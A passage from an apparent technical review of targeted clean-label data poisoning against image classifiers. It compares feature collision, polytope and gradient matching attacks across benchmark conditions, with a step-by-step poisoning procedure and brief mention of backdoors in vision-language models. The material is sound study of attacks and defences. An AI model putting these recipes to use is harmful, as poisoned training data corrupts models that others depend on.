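$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i] .$$

Here $S$ is the full training set and $S \setminus i$ is the same set without image $i$. The value is near 1 if the model classifies the image correctly only when the image is in the training set. Some of these images are oddities that don't help on the test set, while others belong to a kind that will appear there again. The two can't be distinguished from a single example, so Feldman concludes that a model must memorise both to reach the best accuracy. In one calculation, he draws 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a model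 that failed to fit them would lose about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

An attacker who wants to change the prediction on a rare test image may therefore have only one or two training images to counteract. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for test predictions that depend on individual training images in real image sets. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data, then compared how often networks trained with and without a given image classified each test image correctly. They counted a training image and a test image as a pair when the networks substantially memorised the training image and including it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

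| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 1,641 | 1,015 |
| Test images involved | 1,462 (2.9%) | 888 (8.9%) |
| Of these, dependent on a single training image | 1,298 | 774 |

In CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang identified pairs of a training image and a test image where training on the first made the model much more likely to classify the second correctly. When they removed all the training images in these pairs and retrained, accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 2.5 points, nearly all of it from the paired test images.

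A drop of 15 points is often too small to make the model wrong most of the time. The strongest links, above 40 points, were almost always between near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, and the victim's training set may contain no such match for the attacker's target. Feldman and Zhang also did not run any attacks. An outsider can't delete the training image that supports a target and can only add images that compete with it.

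The effect also seems to occur mainly in networks whose layers are all trained. Feldman and Zhang repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 with only the last layer retrained, and the number of training images with substantial memorisation dropped from 18,099 to 38. The frozen layers had already been trained on the full dataset, so the memorisation had presumably happened there. Feldman's account therefore explains little about the 1,099 dogs and fish, but it could be relevant to a network trained from scratch.

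*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general form of the link between rarity and vulnerability. If the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a given test image correctly, the conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisons in a training set of $N$ examples, up to a constant factor. If 100 examples are enough for an ordinary airplane, a training set of 50,000 could tolerate on the order of 500 poisons. If the learner needs 10,000 examples because only one image in 10,000 shows a seaplane from below, the same training set could tolerate on the order of 5.

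Test images that aren't rare can also depend on a small part of the training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained hundreds of thousands of networks from scratch on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They used the results to predict how each training image affects each test image, then searched for small sets of training images whose removal would make the network misclassify a given test image. They estimated that removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images would be enough for about half of 300 random test images, and that removing fewer than 40 would be enough for 20% of them. They retrained networks without the chosen images and confirmed the misclassification in over 90% of cases.

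Mislabelling training images is more powerful than removing them. Ilyas and colleagues found that for half of the test images, 35 well-chosen wrong labels (0.07% of the training set) could change the prediction. That is fewer than the 50 poisons in *Poison Frogs!*, but the attacker must control the labels. Half of a standard test set can't be atypical, so these results suggest that many predictions on ordinary images are fragile too.

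### Confident predictions that flip easily

If only distance from the boundary mattered, a confident prediction would always take more changes to overturn than an uncertain one. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) tested this for text classifiers based on logistic regression, using influence functions to search for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction. For film reviews represented by their word counts, the search found such a set for 78% of test reviews, averaging 151 of the 6,920 training reviews.

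Confident predictions generally needed larger sets, but for many of them a small set was enough. In one case a single training example decided the outcome, although the model's original answer was wrong. The classifier had rated a favourable review as negative, apparently because it shared words such as "sex" and "drugs" with a hostile review in the training set. Without the hostile review, the classifier rated the favourable one correctly.

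The comparison between confidence and set size covers only predictions for which the search found a set, which was about one in ten for graded student essays. The remaining predictions may include many confident ones that are very hard to flip. So some confident predictions are easy to flip, but their share is uncertain.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, found similar exceptions when they changed labels instead of removing examples. In a hate speech dataset, relabelling a few examples could overturn some very confident predictions, while in other datasets confidence closely tracked the number of changes needed. For loan applications, their search found a set of examples to relabel for 61% of cases, and retraining confirmed the flip for 49%. These results don't support their claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can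 always flip a prediction.

These exceptions fit the formula for $\Delta m_t$, because a target with high log-odds can still be easy to move if a few training examples strongly affect it. All of this evidence comes from experiments that trained only a linear classifier on text or tabular data, so they are closer to the last-layer attacks than to attacks on networks trained from scratch.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) shows why such counts can overstate the danger. It defines a test point's robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and also gives the target the attacker's class. Computing this number exactly is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known, and the paper calculates upper and lower bounds instead. In one example, changing two training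 labels was enough for a handwritten 0 to be classified as a 4. The upper bounds averaged about 1% of the training set for digits and over 30% for one set of loan applications. In one census dataset, 5% of test points provably needed more than 500 label changes.

But the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and the victim's training may produce a different one. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels they had identified in the digits data and retrained the model, it assigned the target to the attacker's class only 17% of the time.

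## Do the attacks survive realistic training and a new photograph?

A real attacker has to accept whatever training procedure the victim uses. Researchers who test an attack train the victim's model themselves, and their choices can make the attack look stronger than it is. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) measured how much those choices matter by rerunning published attacks under roughly their original conditions, changing one condition at a time, and then comparing all the attacks under common rules. One of them, Tom Goldstein, had also worked on *Poison Frogs!*, so they weren't hostile outsiders.

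Each trial used a target, a base class, base images and one of ten trained networks, all chosen at random, and most tests consisted of 100 trials. Earlier papers typically used 30 or 50 trials and fixed pairs of classes.

### Surrounding the target

*Poison Frogs!* uses feature collision, which gives each poison almost the same features as the target. This tends to fail when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network, because two images with matching features in one network can have quite different features in another. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues proposed the convex polytope attack, which has the easier goal of surrounding the target with poisons in feature space.

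Surrounding the target is enough because the last layer is linear. Suppose it classifies an image as a frog when the score $w^\top f(x)$ is positive, and training has given all $k$ poisons $x_1, \dots, x_k$ positive scores. Any weighted average of their features then has a positive score too:

$$w^\top \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j f(x_j) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, w^\top f(x_j) > 0, \qquad c_j \ge 0,\ \ \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1 .$$

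The attacker therefore looks for poisons and weights $c_j$ that make the average match the target's features, by minimising

$$\frac{\big\| f(x_t) - \sum_j c_j f(x_j) \big\|^2}{\| f(x_t) \|^2} .$$

This quantity reaches zero as soon as the target is just inside the region between the poisons, so the search does not move it any deeper. A slightly different network may then place the target outside. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed every weight at $1/k$, which pulls the target to the centre. Skipping the search for weights also cut the time to craft five poisons to 47 minutes, compared with 1,002 for convex polytope.

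### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues started from conditions close to those in the original papers. For feature collision, they used 50 poisons and retrained every layer of a small network. For convex polytope, they used five poisons and retrained the last layer of the widely used image network ResNet-18 on 500 images. In both cases the network had been trained on clean versions of the same images, which is not how people normally use transfer learning.

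| Change from the starting conditions | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Standard optimiser, normalisation and augmentation | 51% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| A network the attacker doesn't know | 4% | 16% |
| Target image flipped horizontally | 7% | 40% |

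The "standard optimiser" row combines several ordinary practices. The optimiser is the rule that updates the weights, and the original papers used Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice for image networks. Normalisation rescales the pixel values, and augmentation randomly crops and flips the training images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept Adam and added only normalisation and augmentation, feature collision fell to 42% and convex polytope to 37%. So SGD gave no extra protection against feature collision. It did make convex polytope less effective, but how much less is uncertain because the main text gives 19% and an appendix table gives 12%.

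The original feature collision attack also had an unusually weak victim, a small network that misclassified about a quarter of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images before any poisoning. With standard training, the same design reached 86% accuracy. On ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 4% of the time even when the attacker knew the network. The black-box test also used ResNet-18 victims, so the attack apparently failed there because of the network itself rather than because the attacker didn't know it.

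Much of the 92% success rate also depended on poisons that weren't really clean-label. The original method discourages large pixel changes but doesn't limit them, and one poison made from a picture of a cat was unrecognisable. When changes were capped at 8/255, meaning no colour value could move by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, feature collision worked 7% of the time.

Convex polytope held up better. It succeeded in every trial when the network had been pretrained on a different dataset, which is the more realistic kind of transfer learning. The original papers had not picked unusually easy classes. Feature collision succeeded in 80% of attacks that aimed to get airplanes classified as frogs, the pair used in the original paper, compared with 92% for random pairs. For convex polytope, the figures were 83% and 88%.

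An attack's success rate at a 1% poisoning budget is hard to interpret without the size of the training set, because the rate can change greatly with that size. Convex polytope succeeded every time with 5 poisons among 500 images, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78% between the same two settings.

### The attacks under common rules

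For the shared benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues capped all pixel changes at 8/255. In the transfer learning test, the victim took a frozen network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. In the from-scratch test, 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were poisons. The attacker always crafted the poisons on a ResNet-18.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | From scratch |
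|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The appendix gives somewhat lower transfer figures for the first two attacks, but the pattern is the same. Bullseye Polytope was by far the best attack on a known network, but it lost nine-tenths of its success when the victim used a different one. Moving the target to the centre of the poisons was meant to fix poor transfer between networks, but it didn't, at least for an attacker who crafts the poisons on one network with small pixel changes.

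The from-scratch column averages results from three victim networks. Gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18, 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, gradient matching succeeded in 32% of from-scratch attacks and Bullseye Polytope in 44%. Each method had only 25 trials, so that difference could easily be chance, but Bullseye Polytope clearly can work from scratch in some settings.

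An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can craft poisons on several networks at once. In the transfer test, this raised feature collision's black-box success rate from 17% to 69% with 250 poisons, but that many poisons made up a tenth of the training set and matched the base class in size. With 50 poisons, the rate was 19.5%.

Aghakhani and colleagues had reported better black-box results for their own attack. They crafted five poisons on 18 substitute networks and tested them on eight victim networks, two of which had designs that weren't among the substitutes. An improved version succeeded 41% of the time, averaged over all 90 pairs of classes. But the substitutes had learned from the same images as the victim's network, and the pixel cap was about 25/255, three times the benchmark's. When the substitutes used entirely different training images, success fell to 20–25%. Of these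 tests, that one comes closest to an outsider's position, because the attacker knew neither the victim's network nor its data.

### Matching the gradient

Feature collision and its successors depend on the victim's features staying more or less fixed. When the victim trains from scratch, the features change, so the attacker has to influence the training itself. MetaPoison, a 2020 attack by Huang and colleagues, did this by simulating a few training steps and calculating how changes to the poisons' pixels would affect the result. It was the first attack of its kind to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but it needed 24 partly trained networks and about as much computation as 8,900 passes through the training data.

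Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a much cheaper way. Their starting point is the attack that the clean-label condition forbids, which is to add the target itself to the training set with the wrong label. That would work because each training step would use the gradient

$$g_t = \nabla_w\, \ell\big((x_t, y_p),\, w\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the target and $y_p$ the class the attacker wants. Stepping against this gradient makes the network more likely to give the target that class. Gradient matching creates correctly labelled images that have a similar effect on the weights. If $g_p$ is the average gradient of the poisons, the attacker maximises the cosine of the angle between the two:

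$$\cos(g_t, g_p) = \frac{g_t^\top g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|} .$$

Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of an otter classified as a Labrador. The procedure is as follows.

1. Take a network trained on clean data, freeze its weights, and compute $g_t$ for the otter with the label "Labrador".
2. Choose some Labrador photographs from the training set and add small random changes to their pixels.
3. Shift, crop or flip each photograph at random, as the victim's training would, and compute $g_p$.
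4. Adjust the pixels to increase the cosine, and trim any change that exceeds the cap. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 250 times.
5. Run the search from eight random starting points and keep the set of poisons with the highest cosine.

A training step of size $\alpha$ along a gradient $g$ changes the target's loss under the wrong label by about $-\alpha\, g_t^\top g$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of that loss. The loss falls whenever the angle between $g$ and $g_t$ is less than 90 degrees, so a rough match is enough, but it has to last through training. The attacker aligns the gradients for one set of weights, while the victim starts from random weights and passes through many others. Geiping and colleagues prove that the target's loss keeps falling if the alignment persists and the steps are small enough. They can't prove that it persists, so they measured it. With the poisons included, the alignment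 stayed slightly positive on average throughout training, whereas with clean data it soon turned negative.

The attack needs the random cropping in step 3 to work reliably against a victim who uses augmentation. On CIFAR-10, poisons made without cropping succeeded every time against a victim who didn't use augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time against one who did. Adding cropping raised the success rate against augmentation to 91%. The attacks that were weakened by augmentation in the 2021 tests might therefore have done better if their designers had planned for it.

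With a pixel cap of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attacks on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. The feature collision and Bullseye Polytope objectives succeeded in 1% and 4% of attacks in the same framework. The 45% success rate in the shared benchmark was measured with half that pixel cap. Geiping and colleagues raised the success rate on VGG11 from 8% to 35% by crafting the poisons on six networks of three designs. VGG11 was one of the three, so the attacker had to include the victim's design among the guesses.

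### ImageNet and the "credible threat"

Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching attack was fast enough to try on ImageNet. They estimate that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days on a graphics processor, while their attack took less than four hours. It altered 0.05% of the training images by at most 8/255 per colour value and had an 80% success rate against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

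The 80% is eight successes out of ten targets, with one training run each, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The budget is also a large share of the class the attacker wants, which all the poisons come from. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images are divided into 1,000 classes, so a budget of 0.05% is about 600 images, or half of an average class, and 0.1% is nearly all of it.

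The attacks can work even if the victim collects only some of the poisons. When Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the victim's training data, poisoned and clean alike, all five of their attacks still worked. Three still worked after they removed 70%.

Their hardest test used Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on uploaded images without revealing the model. They used a single target, a 0.1% budget and a cap of 32/255. The wrong class was among the model's top five guesses in all five training runs, but it came first, which is the usual definition of success, in only one.

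Geiping and colleagues concluded that "data poisoning is a credible threat, even for large-scale deep learning systems". They showed that a large training set and random starting weights don't protect a model by themselves; earlier work hadn't settled this. But their conclusion has thin support in the case where the attacker doesn't know the victim's model, because the attack succeeded in one of five runs on one target, with pixel changes four times the benchmark's cap.

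### Results from 2025 and 2026

Gradient matching has looked stronger in recent reruns than it did in 2021. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing poisons from training data, first measured the attacks without a defence. It followed the 2021 benchmark, with 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and 20 trials per attack. At a cap of 8/255, gradient matching succeeded in 75% of trials with training from scratch, Bullseye Polytope in 100% with transfer learning, and feature collision in 15%. At 16/255, gradient matching reached 95%.

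The 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%, which lies above the 45% from 2021 for the same type of network. The cause of the difference isn't clear, but the higher figure is consistent with the 79% average that Xu and colleagues found for airplanes. They also attacked TinyImageNet with only 50 poisons among 100,000 training images, and gradient matching succeeded between 25% and 94% of the time, depending on the targets and the class the attack was meant to assign them.

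In all the tests that produced these high rates, the attacker knew the design of the victim's network. The victims were also ResNets and VGG networks, which are designs about a decade old, and they were mostly trained on tiny images. Success against them is weak evidence that the attacks would work on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or on large pretrained vision models.

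Some backdoor research covers newer models. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor attack in which the attacker designs the trigger without any training images or substitute network. The paper tests it on transformers and older designs, both trained from scratch and fine-tuned. *CBV* (2026) presents a clean-label backdoor attack on vision-language models, which take both images and text, and assumes the attacker knows nothing about the victim's model or training. Both attacks avoid the main difficulty of a targeted attack, which is predicting how an unknown network will represent one unaltered photograph. A backdoor attacker can put the same pattern in the poisons and in the test image, so the network only has to learn that pattern.

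### A new photograph of the target

The success rates above, except those for flipped targets, are for the exact image that the attacker used to craft the poisons. This is realistic for someone who wants to get a particular picture past an upload filter, because they can submit the same file. But Geiping and colleagues illustrate the threat with an attacker who wants a security system that classifies images of luggage to label one particular bag as safe. The system will take its own image of the bag, from an angle the attacker can't choose in advance.

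Schwarzschild and colleagues couldn't photograph the objects in CIFAR-10 again, so they flipped the target images horizontally. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of convex polytope fell from 88% to 40%. Because flipping is such a simple change, they regard these results as an upper bound on how well the attacks would survive a real change of view. That bound may be too low, because the victim networks had trained without augmentation and so had never seen flipped images. A network trained with random flips should give an image and its mirror image more similar features, so an attack that worked on one would be more likely to work on the other. However, these two attacks are less likely to work at all against such a network.

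Aghakhani and colleagues tested real changes of viewing angle, using photographs of cars taken every three or four degrees through a full rotation. They chose 14 cars that the clean models classified reliably and tried to get them classified as frogs. To help the attack work from new angles, they replaced the target's features in the Bullseye Polytope formula with the average features of several views. They still used five poisons.

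When the victim retrained only the last layer, an attack crafted on five views succeeded on about 50% of views that the attacker hadn't used. That was more than 16 percentage points higher than with one view, so an attack based on a single photograph worked on roughly a third of new angles. When the victim retrained all layers, using five views instead of one added 12 points.

An attacker who owns the object can easily photograph it from all sides, so a new camera angle makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who needs only one misclassified frame, but it is far too low against a camera that takes many pictures and goes with the majority. The cars were also a fairly easy test, because with five evenly spaced views, no new angle is more than 36 degrees from one the attacker has used, and turning a car doesn't change the distance, weather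 or background. The pixel cap was again about 25/255.

For training from scratch, Geiping and colleagues provide only indirect evidence. When they used gradient matching with a 1% budget, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two targets at once and 36% for four. The targets were unrelated images from the same class. Views of one object should have more similar gradients, so the same poisons could probably work on several views with a smaller drop in success rate.

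## Which test images should an attack be judged on?

Researchers usually measure an attack by its average success over randomly chosen targets. This average depends on the test conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues found 26% for gradient matching, partly because two of their three victim networks differed from the one the attacker had used, while Xu and colleagues found 78.94% against a ResNet-18 whose design the attacker knew. Even when the network stays the same, the average can hide most of what an attacker or a defender wants to know.

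Xu and colleagues' average success rate of 79% covers 900 pairs of an airplane and a wrong class. The attack never failed on 528 of those pairs and succeeded about 49% of the time on the other 372. So an attacker with one airplane and one wrong class in mind would probably face either near-certain success or something closer to even odds, rather than a 79% chance.

The September 2026 version of this work recommends judging attacks on the hardest targets. Researchers who follow this advice need a way to recognise those targets, preferably without attacking every image. *Not All Samples Are Equal*, the 2025 workshop version, examines what makes some test images more susceptible than others.

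### Following an image through clean training

Xu and colleagues' main measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). It requires only clean training runs:

$$\text{EPA}(x_t) = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_t;\, w_{m,n}) = y_t\big].$$

Here $w_{m,n}$ are the model's weights after epoch $n$ of run $m$, $\hat y$ is the class the model predicts for the target $x_t$ with those weights, and $y_t$ is the correct class. The bracket is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 runs of 40 epochs, so each EPA summarises 4,000 predictions.

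Suppose three runs of four epochs give these predictions for a photograph of an airplane:

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | bird | airplane | airplane | airplane |
| Run 2 | ship | bird | airplane | airplane |
| Run 3 | bird | ship | bird | airplane |

Six of the twelve predictions are right, so the EPA is 0.5. But all three finished models classify the photograph correctly, and an ordinary accuracy test would show nothing unusual. A low EPA can mean that the finished models misclassify an image, or only that they learned it late in training.

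EPA requires the correct label, which a defender may not have for new images. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a substitute, DPS, which is the share of predictions that go to the most frequent class, whichever class that is:

$$\text{DPS}(x_t) = \max_y\ \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_t;\, w_{m,n}) = y\big].$$

In the example, the models predict "airplane" six times, "bird" four times and "ship" twice, so DPS is also 0.5. The two scores are equal whenever the most frequent class is the correct one. When the CIFAR-10 test images are divided into fifths by DPS, the most frequent class is correct for 99.6% of images in the highest fifth, and for 97%, 89%, 70% and 46% in the fifths below it.

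The substitute fails on images that the networks consistently misclassify. Such an image has a high DPS, which marks it as hard to attack, but a low EPA, which marks it as easy. Only nine of the 2,000 images with the highest DPS are like this, so the problem is small at the top of the ranking, but it grows further down.

### How far the weights would have to move

EPA gives each target image one score for all the classes an attacker might want, although the choice of class greatly affects how often attacks succeed. Xu and colleagues' attacks on birds succeeded 60% of the time for the hardest wrong class and 84% for the easiest. For ships, the rates were 67% and 93%. Two other measures take the attacker's chosen class into account.

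The *poisoning distance* $\delta$ starts from a model with clean weights $w_c$. It is the smallest step against the gradient of the target's loss, computed with the attacker's label $y_p$, that makes the model predict $y_p$:

$$\delta = \min\big\{ m > 0 : \hat y(x_t;\, w_c - m\,g) = y_p \big\}, \qquad g = \nabla_w\, \ell\big((x_t, y_p),\, w_c\big).$$

The algorithm doubles the step until the prediction changes, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the smallest step that changes it. The search takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong classes. Xu and colleagues averaged the result over eight clean models.

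Despite its name, $\delta$ is a step size, not a distance. The weights move by $\delta$ times the length of the gradient. If two targets both have a $\delta$ of 0.1 but their gradients have lengths 2 and 10, the weights move by 0.2 for the first and 1.0 for the second. A model that is very sure of the correct class tends to have a longer gradient under the wrong label, so $\delta$ may make its prediction look easier to overturn than it is.

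The other measure, $\tau$, estimates how many poisons the attacker needs. It comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, who asked when an attacker can make training end at one chosen set of weights. Training can settle there only if the gradients of the clean images and the poisons cancel. If $\bar g_c$ and $\bar g_p$ are the average last-layer gradients of the clean images and the poisons, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisons per clean image, then

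$$\bar g_c + \varepsilon\, \bar g_p = 0 .$$

Taking the inner product with the last-layer weights $v$ gives $\langle v, \bar g_c\rangle = -\varepsilon\,\langle v, \bar g_p\rangle$. For a single image, the product of $v$ and the gradient is the rate at which the image's loss changes when all the last-layer weights grow in proportion. With the usual loss and $c$ classes, this rate is never below $-W\big((c-1)/e\big)$, where $W$ is Lambert's function, the inverse of $t e^t$. There is thus a limit to how hard any poison can pull towards larger weights, and the attacker needs enough poisons to outweigh the clean images:

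$$\varepsilon \ \ge\ \tau = \frac{\langle v, \bar g_c\rangle}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)} .$$

With ten classes, the denominator is about 1.10. If the clean images push the other way with a strength of 0.011, the attacker needs at least one poison per hundred clean images. The limit applies whatever the poisons look like. Xu and colleagues apply the formula to the weights after the step of size $\delta$.

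Lu and colleagues point out that the condition is necessary but may not be sufficient for neural networks. Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since many of the attacks failed even though the average $\tau$ for the classes they compared was between 0.04% and 0.34%, well under their budget of 1%.

$\tau$ is also not a true minimum for misclassifying the target, because it applies to only one set of weights. Many other sets would misclassify the same image, some of them perhaps with fewer poisons. Lu and colleagues showed how much this can matter in an experiment with indiscriminate attacks. They chose weights for a ResNet-18 that lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 22 percentage points. By the ten-class formula, reaching those weights would have taken roughly one poison for every three clean images. With only three poisons per hundred, they couldn't reach the chosen weights,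 but retraining still produced weights that lowered accuracy by about 14 points.

That leaves $\delta$ and $\tau$ as rough guides to which attacks are harder. For each of the ten classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong classes with the lowest and highest average success. Each measure put the two in the right order for eight of the ten classes. Guessing would do at least as well about 5% of the time. Both measures were wrong for horses. The differences between averages were usually smaller than the spread among individual images, so an attacker could learn little from either measure about a particular photograph.

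### Attacks on the highest and lowest EPA

To test EPA, Xu and colleagues took the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each CIFAR-10 class. They used gradient matching to try to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight models each time, for a total of 72,000 attacks. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones.

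The gap was much smaller for cats and dogs, where the attacks succeeded on most images regardless of EPA. Clean networks classify only 83% of cats and 86% of dogs correctly, compared with over 90% for every other class.

The high-EPA airplanes are unambiguous images that networks learn early and keep classifying correctly, yet nearly half of the attacks on them succeeded. So ambiguity makes a target easier to attack but isn't required, at least for an attacker who knows the network and controls 500 training images. Xu and colleagues also let the attacker alter images the victim already has instead of adding new ones, which they acknowledge makes the attack notably easier. An outsider who uploads pictures to the web can usually only add new images.

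Giving the attacker more poisons helped surprisingly little on hard targets. Xu and colleagues varied the number of poisons for the ten hardest and ten easiest images. On the hardest, increasing it from 500 to 2,500 raised the success rate from 64% to 73%, a difference that could be due to chance with 80 attacks at each setting. On the easiest, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with only 50 poisons. Switching from a hard target to an easy one would therefore help an attacker about as much as using fifty times as many poisons.

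A large poisoning budget can also hide the difference between targets. With 500 poisons, attacks on dogs succeeded 96% of the time for high-EPA images and 99% for low-EPA ones. With 50 poisons, the figures were 26% and 66%. Since real attackers will often control only a tiny share of the data, tests that poison 1% of it probably understate how much an attack's success depends on the target.

### Successes that needed no attack

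Some of the low-EPA successes are trivial because the clean model already puts the target in the class the attacker wants. One car had an EPA of 0.0275, meaning only 110 of 4,000 predictions were right. The 50 lowest-EPA airplanes are probably mostly images like this, since a clean network that is over 90% accurate can still misclassify dozens of the 1,000 test airplanes.

In their comparison of wrong classes, Xu and colleagues dropped any pair of image and class for which the model assigned the image to the attacker's class in at least one of the 100 clean runs. This removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs, or about 13%.

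They don't seem to have applied the same screen to their headline figures. The attack always succeeded for 58.67% of the airplane pairs and succeeded less than 40% of the time for 17.44%. These shares correspond to 528 and 157 out of 900, the total number of pairs that 100 airplanes and nine wrong classes can form. The 72,000 attacks also cover every combination, whereas a screen would have left fewer.

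The clean models show how large the error could be. Let $a_k$ be the attack's success rate when it aims at class $k$, and let $q_k$ be the share of clean models that assign the target to that class. The poisons account for $a_k - q_k$. Suppose 60% of clean models classify an airplane as a bird, and an attack aimed at "bird" succeeds 95% of the time. The poisons then added 35 percentage points. Out of every 100 runs, 40 would have failed without the poisons, and the poisons changed the outcome in 35 of those.

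Averaged over all nine wrong classes, the correction is

$$\frac{1}{9} \sum_{k \ne y_t} (a_k - q_k) = \bar a - \frac{1 - A}{9},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average success rate and $A$ is the share of clean runs that end with the correct class. A model can give an image only one wrong class at a time, so even an image that every clean model gets wrong produces trivial success for one class in nine. The correction can't exceed 11.1 percentage points.

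Subtracting the maximum correction from 93.83% leaves 82.7%, still far above the 47.28% for high-EPA airplanes. If the 100 airplanes behind the 78.94% average are a fair sample of a class with over 90% accuracy, the correction to that average is at most 1.1 points. Trivial successes therefore explain very little of either result.

Other studies could be affected much more. If any misclassification counts as success, the full error rate $1 - A$ must be subtracted from the attack's success rate. In a task with two classes, such as dogs versus fish, the two calculations are the same. The error rate must also come from finished models. The airplane in the table above has an EPA of 0.5, so subtracting $1 - \text{EPA}$ would remove 50 points for a photograph that all three finished models classified correctly.

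Subtraction does not solve another problem. Suppose every clean model calls an airplane a ship, and the attack makes the model call it a frog. The attack worked, and $q_k$ for "frog" is zero, so there is nothing to subtract. But an attacker who only wanted the airplane to go unrecognised had nothing to gain, because clean models already misclassify it.

The simplest remedy is to attack only images that clean models classify correctly. Xu and colleagues did this in their transfer learning tests, where they trained the victim model as in the transfer test of the 2021 benchmark. They used only targets that the model classified correctly at the end of all 100 clean runs. In these tests, EPA averages the model's confidence in the correct class instead of counting correct predictions.

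| Attack, transfer learning | Success, highest EPA | Success, lowest EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

Comparisons of successful and failed attacks are the best evidence that some correctly classified images are much easier to attack than others. The clean model had more confidence in the attacker's class for the images that were attacked successfully. For feature collision, that confidence averaged 14% before successful attacks and 1% before failed ones. One would expect this difference if the gap between the scores of the correct class and the attacker's class matters.

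### What EPA cannot predict

If only the score gap mattered, a defender could use the finished model's confidence instead of doing the 100 training runs. Xu and colleagues tested this on airplane images that they tried to get misclassified as "bird". They compared high-EPA airplanes with a lower-EPA group that the finished model classified as "airplane" with more than 98% confidence.

| Airplanes aimed at "bird" | Confidence in "airplane" | Average EPA | Attack success |
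|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 99.85% | 0.996 | 46.8% |
| Lower EPA | 99.99% | 0.925 | 90.5% |

The attack succeeded about twice as often on the group that the model was surer about. That group's log-odds were about 9.2, compared with about 6.5 for the other group, so the easier targets were further from the decision boundary. If the finished models were that confident in the right answer, none of the successes can be trivial. The networks had probably learned these airplanes late, and a prediction learned late may rest on fewer training images, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

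Xu and colleagues' test doesn't fully support their conclusion that confidence can't separate hard targets from easy ones. They required confidence above 98%, which removed nearly all the variation in confidence that might have predicted difficulty. They did show that a very confident prediction can be fragile. Low confidence may still be a sign of an easy target, but the attack on low-confidence airplanes in *Poison Frogs!* was too small to settle that.

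EPA also poorly predicts whether an attack on a given image will work, though it can identify a group of unusually vulnerable images. On randomly chosen targets, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only -0.144. If that is the standard correlation coefficient, EPA accounts for about 2% of the variation in success. The contrast between 47% and 94% came from the top and bottom 5% of airplanes, and a random sample consists mostly of images between those extremes.

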